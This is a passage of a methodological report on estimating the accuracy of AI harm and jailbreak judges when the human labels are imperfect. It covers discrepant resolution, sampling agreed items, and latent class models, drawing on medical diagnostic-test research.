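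Hadgu (1996), in *The discrepancy in discrepant analysis*, objected that the resulting estimates are too high, even when a perfect test resolves the disagreements, and advised against using the method at all. Lipman and Astles (1998), in *Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis*, calculated the bias under different conditions. They found that it usually makes the new test look better and that it depends on the share of abnormal specimens, particularly for sensitivity when that share is low.

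Green, Black and Johnson (1998), in *Evaluation of Bias in Diagnostic-Test Sensitivity and Specificity Estimates*, partly defended the common version of re-checking only the disagreements, in which researchers re-test only the specimens that are positive on the new test and negative on culture. Under conditions typical of chlamydia testing, its estimates of specificity had only a small bias, generally smaller than the bias from using culture alone. Its estimates of sensitivity were less reliable, because they depended critically on whether culture's specificity was exactly 100% or slightly lower.

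A made-up example shows why such a small difference matters. Of 10,000 patients, 500 have chlamydia, and culture detects 350 of them. The new test detects 90% of infections and is negative for 98% of uninfected patients, and its errors are independent of culture's. If culture never gives a false positive, comparing the new test with culture gives the correct sensitivity of 90% but too low a specificity, 96.6%. A perfect re-test of the specimens that were positive only on the new test corrects the estimated specificity to 98.0% but raises the estimated sensitivity to 92.8%, which is too high.

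If culture has a specificity of 99.5% instead, it gives about 48 false positives. The new test is correctly negative for nearly all of these patients, but researchers don't re-test them, so each counts as an infection the new test missed. The sensitivity after re-testing is then 84.7%, so a change of half a percentage point in culture's specificity has moved the estimate from too high to too low. Human harm labelers may well have a specificity below 99.5%, so a developer who re-checked only the judge's apparent false alarms would face the same problem.

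Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson (1999), in *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard*, took a middle position, arguing that discrepant resolution always raises the estimates, which may bring them closer to the truth or take them further away. A researcher therefore can't assume that either the original or the revised figures are less biased.

By 2007 the FDA had rejected the practice, calling it "just a more complicated wrong solution" to the problem of an imperfect reference. It said it knew of no valid way to estimate sensitivity and specificity by resolving only the disagreements, even with a reference standard as the resolver. Its guidance uses the 220 patients from the earlier section on agreement, where a new test and an older one disagree about nine. A perfect resolver agrees with the new test on eight of the nine, and the revised table gives the new test a sensitivity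 of 45/46 (98%) and a specificity of 174/174 (100%).

The true values are 86% and 99%. Positive percent agreement with the older test was 91%, so re-testing the disagreements with a perfect resolver more than doubled the error in the sensitivity. Both tests had missed the same six patients, and the revised table still counts them as healthy. The nine re-tests show that the new test was right more often than the old one when the two tests disagreed. The FDA accepts this but says that the re-tests can't show how much better the new test is.

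### A published case with perfect scores

Two years later, Higgins, Lombos and colleagues (2009), in *Verification of the ProPneumo-1 assay for the simultaneous detection of Mycoplasma pneumoniae*, evaluated a commercial DNA test for two bacteria that cause respiratory infections. They compared its results for one of the bacteria, *Chlamydophila pneumoniae*, with those of their laboratory's own DNA test on 58 specimens. The new test was positive for 10 of the 11 positives and negative for 45 of the 47 negatives, for a sensitivity of 91% and a specificity of 96%. After a third DNA test resolved the three disagreements, both figures were 100%.

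The third test matched the new test in all three disagreements. Higgins and colleagues used it on every specimen, including those where the first two tests agreed. But they defined the correct result as the one given by any two of the three tests, so the third test could never overturn an agreement between the first two. The totals in their revised table don't match those in the original, although applying their rule to the original 58 specimens also gives 100% on both measures.

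The results for the other bacterium, *Mycoplasma pneumoniae*, suggest that the resolver shared errors with the new test. Four specimens that had grown the bacterium in culture were negative on both the new test and the resolver. Higgins and colleagues suspect that up to ten years of storage and repeated thawing had destroyed the DNA. If so, the cultures were right and both DNA tests were wrong, but the four count as culture errors under the two-of-three rule. The new test's reported sensitivity for this bacterium rose from 95% to 100%.

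An AI resolver could cause the same problem in a harm validation by confirming mistakes that it shares with the judge.

Medical researchers still use the practice. *Clinical Performance of the Xpert® CT/NG Test for Detection of Chlamydia trachomatis* used DNA sequencing to settle the disagreements between two commercial tests, and reported 100% sensitivity for urine samples. The systematic review *Evaluation of the performance of nucleic acid amplification tests (NAATs)* warns that studies of vaginal swabs for chlamydia and gonorrhea may report inflated accuracy because of this practice.

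### The FAR.AI validation

*AI Security Leaderboard*, the FAR.AI report from an earlier section, used discrepant resolution to validate an AI evaluator. The evaluator decides whether a response is "jailbroken", roughly meaning that it gives detailed, usable help with the harmful request. In the first pass, FAR.AI's experts marked 260 of the 600 responses jailbroken and the other 340 not. The evaluator missed 74 of the 260 (28.5%) and wrongly flagged 10 of the 340 (2.9%).

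Reviewers then labeled the 84 disagreements again. They overturned 18 of the human labels: 16 of the 74 that had counted as misses and two of the 10 that had counted as false alarms. The report's final tables use the new labels, which give a miss rate of 23.6% and a false-alarm rate of 2.3%.

The re-check had two strengths. The reviewers read each request and response without knowing how the evaluator or the first expert had labeled it, or which of the two had called it jailbroken. FAR.AI also published the first-pass results alongside the final ones, so readers can see how much the re-check changed.

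The second pass also appears to have caught real mistakes. The experts had marked five of 100 responses from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as jailbroken, and the evaluator had flagged none of the five, so its miss rate for that model was 100%. The second pass overturned all five labels, so there were no longer any jailbroken responses from that model for the evaluator to miss. Because there were so few positive labels, a few mistakes had determined the miss rate.

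But the reviewers didn't look at the other 516 responses, on which the evaluator and the expert had agreed (186 jailbroken and 330 not jailbroken). Those labels were all counted as correct in the final tables. The last column below shows what would happen at an assumed label error rate of 5% in each group.

| | First pass | After re-checking the 84 disagreements | If 5% of agreed labels are also wrong |
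|---|---|---|---|
| Miss rate | 74/260 = 28.5% | 58/246 = 23.6% | 74.5/253.2 = 29.4% |
| False-alarm rate | 10/340 = 2.9% | 8/354 = 2.3% | 17.3/346.8 = 5.0% |

If 5% of the agreed labels were wrong, 16.5 of the 330 responses that both passed would be jailbroken, and the evaluator would have missed them all. Of the 186 that both flagged, 9.3 would be false alarms. The miss rate and the false-alarm rate would both be higher than in the first pass, so the re-check would have moved both estimates in the wrong direction. An error rate of about 4% among the agreed labels is enough to cancel the improvement in the miss rate, and 1.3% is enough to cancel the improvement in the false-alarm rate.

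The actual error rate among the agreed labels may be lower than 5%. Under the assumptions used earlier, the experts' kappa of 0.80 implies each labeler is wrong on about 5% of responses, or 31 of the 600. If the second pass found 18 of those, about 13 remain among the 516 agreed responses, or 2.5%. The evaluator's miss rate would then be 26.5% and its false-alarm rate 3.6%. Any mistakes the labelers share would add to these figures.

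Even if the second pass made no mistakes, 23.6% and 2.3% are only the lowest error rates the evaluator could have on these 600 responses, so "minimum" describes them more accurately than "final".

Other AI studies have re-checked disagreements without using the results to revise the main accuracy figure. For *DyMT-ESB* (2026), a test of social bias in conversations, annotators re-checked the items where they had disagreed with the judge. They saw the judge's label and reasoning, then decided whether the label was acceptable. They often accepted it, but the reasoning may have influenced them. The study uses these answers only to describe ambiguous cases, which is appropriate.

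In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) had people review every benchmark label that either of two AI judges disagreed with in a set of 990 items. The reviewers didn't know which judge had given which answer. The main accuracy figures still use the original labels, so they include the benchmark's errors but avoid any bias from correcting only labels the judges disagreed with.

### Re-checking some of the agreements

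The solution is to review some of the agreed outputs too. Hawkins and colleagues credit the idea to Meier, who suggested in 1998 that the resolver also test a random sample of the specimens on which the two tests agree. They worked out how to calculate the estimates and their standard errors. The FDA guidance accepts this design if the resolver is a reference standard and the researcher adjusts the calculation for the unequal sampling.

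The method treats the four cells of the two-by-two table as separate groups. The researcher reviews a random sample from each group and assumes that the rest of the group has the same share of harmful outputs. Let n be the number of outputs in a group and r the share of reviewed outputs that the reviewer finds harmful. The subscript "both" stands for outputs that the judge and the human marked harmful, "J" for those only the judge did, "H" for those only the human did, and "neither" for the rest. Then:

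Se_J = (n_both·r_both + n_J·r_J) / (n_both·r_both + n_J·r_J + n_H·r_H + n_neither·r_neither)

The numerator estimates the number of harmful outputs that the judge flagged, and the denominator estimates the total number of harmful outputs. Specificity uses 1 − r in place of r, with the groups that the judge passed in the numerator. The formulas don't require independent errors, because the review measures shared mistakes directly.

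FAR.AI could have added 100 of the 516 responses on which the labels agreed to its second pass. The table below combines real results for the disagreements with invented results for the two agreed groups. The invented results are based on reviewers finding two wrong labels among 40 responses that both had marked jailbroken, and three among 60 that neither had.

| Marked jailbroken by | Responses | Reviewed | Found jailbroken | Weight | Estimated total jailbroken |
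|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 186 | 40 | 38 | 4.65 | 176.7 |
| Evaluator only | 10 | 10 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Expert only | 74 | 74 | 58 | 1 | 58 |
| Neither | 330 | 60 | 3 | 5.5 | 16.5 |

The weight is the number of responses in the group divided by the number reviewed. Each of the three jailbroken responses in the last row represents 5.5 in the full set, so the evaluator missed an estimated 58 + 16.5 = 74.5 of 253.2 jailbroken responses, or 29.4%. It wrongly flagged 9.3 + 8 = 17.3 of the 346.8 other responses, or 5.0%.

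Without the weights, the evaluator's miss rate would come out far too high. Of the 184 reviewed responses, 101 are jailbroken, and the evaluator missed 61 of those, or 60%. This rate is inflated because the review covers every disagreement but only about a fifth of the agreements.

A similar problem can affect benchmarks built from disagreements. For *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a dataset for identifying attributes of speakers from text, the researchers chose many items because Claude 3.7 Sonnet disagreed with the original labels. People then relabeled these items without seeing the model's answers. The researchers acknowledge that this may be circular, because they also evaluate Claude on the resulting benchmark. Blind labeling protects the new labels from the model's influence, but it doesn't make the selected items representative.

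Including agreed items also improves blinding. Reviewers who know that every item is a disagreement may be more willing to overturn a label, because they know it is in doubt. If more than half of the items are agreements, as in the example, reviewers have less reason to suspect any particular label.

A sample of 100 still leaves a lot of uncertainty. Three errors in 60 responses are compatible with an error rate of about 2% to 14% in that group, which alone would put the evaluator's miss rate between 26% and 37%. This range shows the uncertainty better than a single figure of 23.6%. With only 516 agreed responses, FAR.AI could also have reviewed them all, which would have taken about six times as much work as its second pass.

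Sampling avoids more resolver tests in larger studies. In a made-up example by Hawkins and colleagues, a new test has a sensitivity of 90% against an imperfect reference in 3,000 patients. A perfect resolver tests 200 patients from each of the four groups, and the weighted estimate of sensitivity is 95.6%. Using the same resolver results only to revise the disagreements would give 98.6%. They calculate that the 800 resolver tests give as much information about sensitivity as testing about 1,450 patients chosen without regard to the first two tests.

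The method requires many more reviews when harm is rare. In the earlier example with 500 harmful outputs among 100,000, the judge and the humans agree that 96,540 outputs are harmless, and if their errors are independent, only five of those are harmful. A reviewer who checked 1,000 of the 96,540 would probably find none. But finding none in 1,000 is compatible with a rate of up to about 0.3%, or 290 harmful outputs in the whole group. Even if the reviewer had checked every other output perfectly, the judge's sensitivity could be anywhere from 0.57 to 0.91. Narrowing that range to five percentage points would take about 10,000 reviews.

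The reviewers would also have to make almost no errors. If they wrongly marked just 0.1% of the harmless outputs in that group as harmful, they would add about 97 false misses to the estimate, and the judge's sensitivity would appear to be 0.75 instead of 0.90.

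## Inferring a hidden true label from human and AI labels together

Even well-designed re-checking relies on a reviewer whose labels count as correct. Some statisticians instead treat each human label and each judge verdict as a noisy measurement of a true label that nobody observes. They combine these labels and verdicts in one statistical model, which this report calls a latent truth model. The model estimates how accurate each human or AI rater is from how the raters agree and disagree.

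Corrections that treat human labels as the truth cannot use this information. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, for example, leaves modeling human disagreement to future work.

### The model for two humans and a judge

Suppose that two humans, A and B, and a judge, J, label the same outputs. Each rater has a sensitivity and a specificity, and a share θ of the outputs is harmful. If the raters' errors are conditionally independent, the probability that all three mark an output harmful is:

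P(all three) = θ·Se_A·Se_B·Se_J + (1 − θ)(1 − Sp_A)(1 − Sp_B)(1 − Sp_J)

The first term covers harmful outputs, which all three raters catch, and the second covers harmless outputs on which all three raise a false alarm. For a rater who chooses "not harmful", Se becomes 1 − Se and 1 − Sp becomes Sp. The probability that only the judge flags an output is therefore:

P(only J) = θ(1 − Se_A)(1 − Se_B)·Se_J + (1 − θ)·Sp_A·Sp_B·(1 − Sp_J)

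Three yes-or-no labels can form eight patterns, and each has a probability of this kind. The likelihood of the whole sample is the product of these probabilities over all outputs:

L = P(pattern 1)^n₁ × P(pattern 2)^n₂ × … × P(pattern 8)^n₈

where n₁ is the number of outputs with the first pattern, and so on. The researcher looks for the harm rate and error rates that make L as large as possible.

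The model uses the judge's verdicts to help infer which outputs are harmful, but it also includes the judge's error rates and discounts the verdicts accordingly. If the model's assumptions hold, the verdicts add information without favoring the judge, which avoids the incorporation bias that made re-checking the disagreements misleading.

### Why three raters are enough and two are not

The eight possible patterns of labels from three raters give seven free frequencies, because the eighth follows from the total. The model also has seven unknowns (the harm rate, three sensitivities and three specificities), so three raters provide just enough data. One human and one judge provide too little, with three free frequencies for five unknowns.

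The half-harmful sample shows what goes wrong with two raters. The human and the judge both flagged 4,051 of the 10,000 outputs, only the human flagged 499, only the judge flagged 549, and neither flagged 4,901. These three explanations all predict exactly those counts:

| Explanation | Harm rate | Se_H | Sp_H | Se_J | Sp_J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both make mistakes | 50% | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
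| The human is always right | 45.5% | 1 | 1 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| The judge is always right | 46% | 0.88 | 0.91 | 1 | 1 |

More outputs can't settle which explanation is correct, because all three would predict the larger table equally well.

A third rater helps because each pair of raters provides a separate measure of agreement. Let D be a rater's sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 0 for a rater who guesses and 1 for a perfect one. If errors are independent, the covariance between two raters' labels is θ(1 − θ) times the product of their D values. The judge's D can then be worked out from the three covariances:

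cov(A, J)·cov(B, J) / cov(A, B) = θ(1 − θ)·D_J²

If each human agrees closely with the judge but less with the other human, the judge must be more accurate than either human. The share of outputs that all three flag then makes it possible to separate θ from D_J without knowing the true label of any output.

Swapping "harmful" and "harmless" in the hidden true labels turns a model with three good raters into one with three raters who are worse than chance, yet both models predict the same counts. Adding more raters does not resolve this ambiguity. Kadane (2026), in *A Dirichlet‐Multinomial Gibbs Algorithm for Assessing the Accuracy of Binary Tests*, explains that the data support both versions equally, so the researcher has to assume that the raters are generally better than chance.

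The weakest useful assumption is that sensitivity and specificity add up to more than 1. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) reports tests of a small model that accepted 79% of incorrect answers and 88% of correct ones, so its verdicts still carried a little information. A stricter assumption, that every error rate is below 50%, would exclude this model. Majority voting over repeated runs relies on the stricter assumption, and would make the model accept even more incorrect answers.

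Two raters can be enough to estimate both harm rates and error rates if they label two sets of outputs with different harm rates, an approach that Kadane traces to Hui and Walter. Tabulating one rater's labels against the other's gives three free frequencies for each set. The six frequencies match the six unknowns, which are a harm rate for each set and two error rates for each rater. A developer could have one human and one AI judge label both a test set in which half the outputs are harmful and a sample of live traffic. But the method assumes that each rater's error rates are the same in both sets, which is doubtful if the test set contains blatant requests and the traffic contains subtle ones.

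### The Dawid and Skene loop

The method in Dawid and Skene's *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (1979) estimates the true labels and each rater's error rates together. It starts with a guess at which outputs are harmful and counts each rater's errors against that guess. It then uses those error rates in Bayes' theorem to calculate the probability that each output is harmful, and repeats both steps with the updated probabilities. Dawid and Skene developed the method for errors in patient records and described it as "slow but sure". It is still widely used, and Toloka, a data-labeling company, documents a version in its software for combining labels.

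The table below uses the half-harmful sample again, now with two humans who each have a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.99. All three raters' errors are independent. A 1 means "harmful".

| A | B | Judge | Outputs | Majority vote | Chance harmful, after one round | Chance harmful, at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3,645 | harmful | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 405 | harmful | 99.5% | 99.9% |
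| 1 | 0 | 1 | 406 | harmful | 99.3% | 99.8% |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 406 | harmful | 99.3% | 99.8% |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 94 | harmless | 26% | 48% |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 94 | harmless | 26% | 48% |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 143 | harmless | 18% | 31% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 4,807 | harmless | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The majority vote is the starting guess. It marks 4,862 outputs harmful and 5,138 harmless, so the first estimate of θ is 0.486. The judge flagged 4,457 of the outputs marked harmful, for a sensitivity of 0.917, and 143 of those marked harmless, for a specificity of 0.972. Each human has a sensitivity of 0.916 and a specificity of 0.982.

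The researcher then uses these rates to reconsider every pattern. For an output that only the judge flagged, the two terms of the formula are:

harmful: 0.486 × 0.084 × 0.084 × 0.917 = 0.0031

harmless: 0.514 × 0.982 × 0.982 × 0.028 = 0.0138

The chance that such an output is harmful is 0.0031/(0.0031 + 0.0138), or 18%. The majority vote treated all 143 of these outputs as false alarms, but now about 26 of them count as harmful.

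Adding up the probabilities for all eight patterns gives an estimated 4,931 harmful outputs. The judge flagged 4,477 of these, so its estimated sensitivity is now 0.908. It also flagged 123 of the other 5,069 outputs, so its estimated specificity is 0.976. One round has moved the estimates about halfway to the true values of 0.90 and 0.98, and further rounds move them the rest of the way. By the end, the method estimates that about 45 of the 143 outputs flagged only by the judge are harmful, which is correct.

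The method can also work when harm is rare. In the example with 500 harmful outputs among 100,000, one human's labels gave the judge an apparent sensitivity of 0.29. If two humans labeled the outputs and errors were independent, the model's estimate would center on the true value of 0.90. But the two humans would have to provide 200,000 labels, and with only 500 harmful outputs the margin of error would still be at least 2.6 percentage points.

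### Prior beliefs and difficult items

The Bayesian version of the model also uses the researcher's prior beliefs about the labelers, which can be expressed as beta distributions. Suppose the prior for a labeler's sensitivity is equivalent to having seen the labeler catch 18 of 20 harmful outputs. If the labeler then catches 80 of another 100, the updated estimate is 98/120, or 0.82, which lies between the prior value of 0.90 and the 0.80 observed in the new data.

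The true labels are unknown, so Kadane's method draws them at random. In each round, it draws the number of truly infected patients within each pattern of test results, using the current probabilities of infection. It then draws a sensitivity and a specificity for each test, given those infections, and recalculates the probabilities. After thousands of rounds, the spread of the drawn values shows how uncertain each estimate is, whereas the Dawid and Skene loop ends with a single best estimate.

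Priors also allow a researcher to fit the model to one human and one judge. Kadane argues that data can be informative even when they can't determine every unknown. For example, knowing only the sum of two numbers doesn't tell us how it splits between them, but it changes which values are plausible for each. For a harm judge, the answer would depend heavily on the prior for the human error rates. Fixing those rates exactly would give the correction for known error rates, while a prior allows for uncertainty about them.

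Another extension allows some outputs to be harder than others. The basic model gives a labeler the same 10% chance of missing a blatant threat as a veiled one. GLAD, a model from 2009, instead calculates the chance of a correct label from the labeler's ability a and the item's easiness b:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a·b))

On a very hard item, b is close to zero and every labeler is guessing. But the model keeps a competent labeler's chance of being right at 50% or above, so it doesn't fit outputs that mislead nearly everyone, such as threats in slang that no labeler knows.

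Dawid and Skene's method also needs more data when raters score on a scale. Ahn (2026) points out in *AGORA* that a five-point scale requires a five-by-five table of probabilities for each rater, and a few hundred items leave only a few observations for each entry. Ahn's model uses the order of the scale, so each rater needs just one reliability value and four thresholds. Ahn proves that Dawid and Skene's method needs several times as many items to be equally accurate, even when the assumptions of both models are correct. The problem is much smaller for yes-or-no harm labels, which need only two error rates per rater.

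### When the raters share errors

All the results so far depend on conditional independence. Suppose instead that 250 of the 5,000 harmful outputs in the half-harmful sample use slang that neither the humans nor the judge recognize. Each rater still misses 500 harmful outputs in total, but all three miss these 250.

The model would count nearly all of the 250 as harmless, because nobody flagged them. It would estimate a harm rate of 47.5% instead of 50%, and a sensitivity of 0.95 for every rater instead of 0.90. It would also fit the data perfectly, because it has seven unknowns and only seven frequencies to fit, which leaves no data to test whether the errors are independent.

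If the judge does recognize the slang, its errors are independent of the humans' errors and it catches 225 of the 250 outputs. Only the judge flags these 225, and the model classifies nearly all of them as false alarms. The judge's estimated specificity falls from 0.98 to 0.94, and the humans' estimated sensitivity is again too high. A latent truth model can therefore underestimate a judge's specificity when the human labelers miss the same harmful outputs and the judge correctly flags them.

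Shared false alarms matter more when harm is rare. If the two humans in the rare-harm example share half of their false alarms, the model would estimate the harm rate at 1.1% instead of 0.5% and the judge's sensitivity at 0.41 instead of 0.90. It would do no better than the "both" rule did in the same situation.

Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, used simulations to measure the effect of shared errors. Each simulated dataset had 500 patients, about half of them infected, and five tests. Four resembled blood tests, with a typical sensitivity of 0.65 and specificity of 0.90. The fifth resembled a bacterial culture, with a sensitivity of 0.65 and a specificity of 0.99. In one scenario, the blood tests tended to miss the same infected patients, while the culture's errors were independent of the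 blood tests' errors.

Keddie and colleagues analyzed 1,000 such datasets in several ways. The table shows how often the 95% interval contained the true value, which should happen about 95% of the time.

| Analysis | Culture sensitivity | Culture specificity | Blood-test sensitivity | Blood-test specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Culture treated as perfect | 0% | 0% | 89% | 0% |
| All tests imperfect, errors independent | 95% | 8% | 80% | 95% |
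| All tests imperfect, shared misses modeled | 95% | 97% | 96% | 98% |

The culture's zeros in the first row are automatic, because that analysis fixes its sensitivity and specificity at 100%. The zero for the blood tests is more serious, because treating the culture as perfect made their specificity look 10 to 20 points too low across all the scenarios. Wrongly assuming independence distorted the estimates much less overall, and Keddie and colleagues conclude that this is still much better than treating an imperfect test as perfect.

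In the second row, when all four blood tests miss an infection, the model tends to classify the patient as healthy and count the culture's correct positive result as a false alarm. Similarly, if a harm judge is validated against four labelers with the same training, its estimated specificity could be too low because the labelers miss the same harms.

### Adding dependence to the model

One way to model shared errors is to let sensitivity vary from patient to patient. Keddie and colleagues give each infected patient a random value s, which might reflect the severity of the infection, and write:

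Se for this patient = 1 / (1 + e^(−(α + β·s)))

The higher a patient's s, the easier it is for all the blood tests to detect the disease. If β is 0, the errors are independent. In the main simulations β was 1, so the sensitivity was between 0.48 and 0.78 for the middle half of patients. The same kind of term can describe healthy patients who tend to get false positives on several tests. Unlike GLAD, this model allows accuracy far below 50% on the hardest cases.

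In these simulations, adding a shared-miss term reduced precision by no more than 2% when errors were in fact independent, so Keddie and colleagues recommend it even to researchers who are unsure whether errors are shared. The most general version, with a term for each group of patients, had technical problems in 3% to 13% of the simulations and gave less precise results for the culture.

Kadane divides the tests into groups, allowing any kind of dependence within a group but none between groups. Kadane applies this method to four chlamydia tests on 3,551 patients. Two of the tests amplify the bacterium's DNA, and 59 patients were positive on both of these but negative on the other two. Two positive results would be strong evidence of infection if all the errors were independent, but the second result adds much less if DNA tests tend to give false positives for the same patients. Kadane therefore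 puts the two DNA tests in one group and warns that another grouping could give quite different results.

A researcher could group harm raters in the same way, for example by putting labelers from the same company in one group and judges built on the same language model in another. Repeated verdicts from one judge also belong together, since the judge will often make the same mistake on the same output, and ten runs are therefore not ten independent raters. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* uses a separate model for such correlated repeats.

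Estimating these extra terms requires more data. With three raters, the basic model already uses all seven free frequencies. Adding two covariances for each of the three pairs of raters, one for harmful outputs and one for harmless ones, would add six unknowns. Five raters provide 31 free frequencies for 11 basic unknowns, which leaves enough to estimate a few dependence terms and test the model's fit.

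Without any restriction on how raters' errors are related, even a large panel's labels can't narrow the range of possible harm rates, because any pattern of labels could come from either harmful or harmless outputs. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) notes that Dawid and Skene's estimates rely on independence, and that researchers who drop this assumption can only calculate bounds. The paper's solution is to measure the raters' accuracy separately, then convert the limits on sensitivity and specificity into limits on the harm rate.

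### Models that fit equally well

The FDA warned in its 2007 guidance that the assumptions of a latent truth model are often hard to verify. The agency called it "more troublesome" that models can fit the data equally well but give very different accuracy estimates. It recommended reporting results from a range of models and assumptions.

Keddie and colleagues did this with data from 320 patients in Thailand who had a fever and possible melioidosis, a bacterial infection. Each patient had a culture and four blood tests. The researchers assumed in every model that the culture never gives a false positive, but their assumptions about whether the blood tests shared errors varied between models. Two of the blood tests, IHA and ELISA, appear in this table.

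| Blood tests share errors among | Culture sensitivity | IHA specificity | ELISA specificity | Patients positive on all five tests (actual: 69) | Patients negative on all five (actual: 60) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 61% | 87% | 97% | 49 | 55 |
| Infected patients | 60% | 84% | 97% | 63 | 50 |
| Uninfected patients | 74% | 75% | 88% | 49 | 62 |
| Both | 67% | 76% | 95% | 65 | 58 |

The independence model predicted that 49 patients would be positive on every test, but 69 were. An excess of unanimous results is a sign of shared errors, though researchers can detect the excess only if they have more raters than the model needs. The last model predicted the full set of results best, and the two models above it did almost as well. Yet the three models' estimates of the culture's sensitivity were 60%, 74% and 67%. Reporting only one of these estimates would hide most of the uncertainty.

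A researcher validating a harm judge could fit one model in which all errors are independent, one in which the humans tend to miss the same harms, and one in which the humans and the judge tend to miss the same harms, then publish all the results. If the three estimates of the judge's sensitivity are 0.90, 0.88 and 0.89, the choice of model hardly matters. If they range from 0.70 to 0.95, the labels aren't enough to validate the judge.

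### Anchoring the model with trusted labels

Labels from a more reliable source can show which model is right. The FDA refers to work by the statisticians Albert and Dodd on how to choose which subjects to check this way and how to do the calculations. In a latent truth model, an output with a trusted "harmful" label contributes only the first term of the formula, and one with a trusted "harmless" label contributes only the second. All other outputs keep both terms.

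In the sample where 250 slang outputs misled all three raters, the raters unanimously passed 5,053 outputs. The independence model implies that only about one of these is harmful. If a specialist who knows the slang reviewed a random 200 of them and found ten harmful ones, the model would clearly be wrong. The specialist's findings would suggest that about 250 of the 5,053 are harmful, which would lower the judge's estimated sensitivity from 0.95 to 0.90.

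The estimate is still rough. Ten in 200 is compatible with about 140 to 450 harmful outputs in the group, and with a sensitivity between 0.86 and 0.92. But the three raters' labels alone would have given a precise but wrong estimate. As with re-checking, the trusted subset has to include outputs on which the raters agree. Its labels also have to come from someone who doesn't share the raters' blind spots, because a fourth labeler who didn't know the slang would only have confirmed the model's error.

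With enough trusted labels, researchers can measure each rater's accuracy directly. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) does this for panels of AI judges that choose the better of two answers. A judge that is right on c of n calibration items gets a weight of log((c + 1)/(n − c + 1)). With 100 items, a judge that is right on 90 gets a weight of about 2.1, and one that is right on 50 gets 0. A judge that is right on only 30 gets about −0.8, so its vote counts in favor of the answer it didn't choose.

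In Li's tests, using every judge gave better probabilities than using only the five most accurate, after Li further adjusted the probabilities to fit the calibration labels. On one benchmark with 174 judges, discarding the weaker ones roughly doubled the log loss, a measure of error in the predicted probabilities. Even poor judges were useful because their disagreements showed which items were uncertain. However, Li treats the calibration labels as correct, so any errors in them carry over into the weights.

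### Human and AI ratings in one model

Researchers have started to put human and AI raters into the same statistical model, mostly for tasks other than safety. In *All that Glitters*, Hardy (2025) studied ratings of math teaching in American elementary schools. The 63 human raters were experts who had passed a certification exam and met every two weeks to standardize their scoring. They still agreed poorly. The correlation between two raters' scores for how well teachers explained the math was only 0.27.

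Hardy compared the experts with two families of AI raters. One consisted of small language models, called encoders, trained on the human ratings. The other came from a 2023 study that prompted GPT models without training them for the task. By the usual measures, the encoders seemed better than the experts. On explanations, for example, an encoder's rating had a correlation of 0.46 with a randomly chosen expert's. The GPT ratings hardly correlated with the experts', with correlations of 0.04 to 0.12 on the four items they covered.

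Low correlation can mean that an AI rater is poor or that the human ratings are noisy. To distinguish these, Hardy divided the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two rater families' reliabilities. If the observed correlation is 0.10 and the reliabilities are 0.15 and 0.10, the corrected correlation is 0.10/√0.015, or 0.82, so noise would explain most of the weak result. After this correction, the encoders agreed well with the experts on most items, but the GPT models didn't, so noise in the human ratings doesn't explain the GPT models' poor agreement.

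The encoders' apparent advantage on explanations was also misleading. When Hardy measured how consistently ratings distinguished one teacher from another, the experts' ratings scored 0.15 and the encoders' scored 0.00. The encoders had probably learned to recognize speech patterns that often accompany high scores, without measuring how well the teacher explained anything. A developer who checked only agreement with human labels would have missed this problem.

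Hardy's latent truth model gives each lesson an unobserved "gold" score ξ for each item. Each rater, human or AI, has a bias φ and a variability ψ:

P(rating is k) ∝ exp{−[k − (ξ + φ)]² / (2ψ²)}

A severe rater, whose ratings tend to fall below the gold score, has a negative φ, and an erratic rater has a large ψ. Hardy estimated φ separately for Black and White teachers to test whether a rater was harsher on one group after accounting for the inferred quality of the lessons. The GPT models were less fair than the experts on three of the four items. The encoders did not have this problem on those four items, but they were biased against Black teachers on another item, where fewer than 1% of the training labels had the top score.

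Hardy also estimated what would happen if schools combined AI and human ratings. Adding GPT ratings would make a human's ratings less reliable. With a group of encoders, one administrator who observed two lessons could match two administrators who observed five each, with 80% less human time. But Hardy warns that the encoders would copy any bias the human raters shared, because they learned from those raters. A harm judge trained on human labels would also copy the labelers' shared bias, and a statistical model that assumes independent errors would then treat the resulting agreement as evidence that the labels are correct.

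Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) show in *BayesJudge* how much the choice of raters can affect the result. Three experts, five crowd workers and GPT-4o-mini compared pairs of text summaries, and the paper's model combined their labels. GPT-4o-mini compared each pair in both orders, so the paper's model could separate GPT-4o-mini's rating of the summaries from its bias toward the first or second position. To test the model, they hid one person's labels and predicted them from everyone else's.

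| Labels used for the prediction | Accuracy on experts' labels | Accuracy on crowd workers' labels |
|---|---|---|
| Other humans only | 43.7% | 68.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini only | 59.5% | 39.2% |
| Both | 65.3% | 42.3% |

Adding GPT-4o-mini improved the predictions for experts by more than 20 points and worsened those for crowd workers by even more. With humans only, the five crowd workers dominated the inferred verdict. GPT-4o-mini's labels were closer to the experts' and pulled the verdict toward them. That may be an improvement if the experts are right, but we can't tell from the inferred verdict whether they are. If two groups have different standards, there may be no single true label, and the inferred one depends partly on how many people from each group are on the panel.

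The loop also produces an answer when the data can't support one. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (Al Mujahid, Chatterjee and Imran, 2026) used Dawid and Skene's method to combine two language models' labels for more than 35,000 code comments. One of the classifications had six categories. With two raters, that gives 35 free frequencies for estimating the model's 65 unknowns, so the results depend on the loop's starting values or on further assumptions. Two people had carefully labeled 500 comments, and adding those labels to the model as trusted ones would have supplied much of the missing information.

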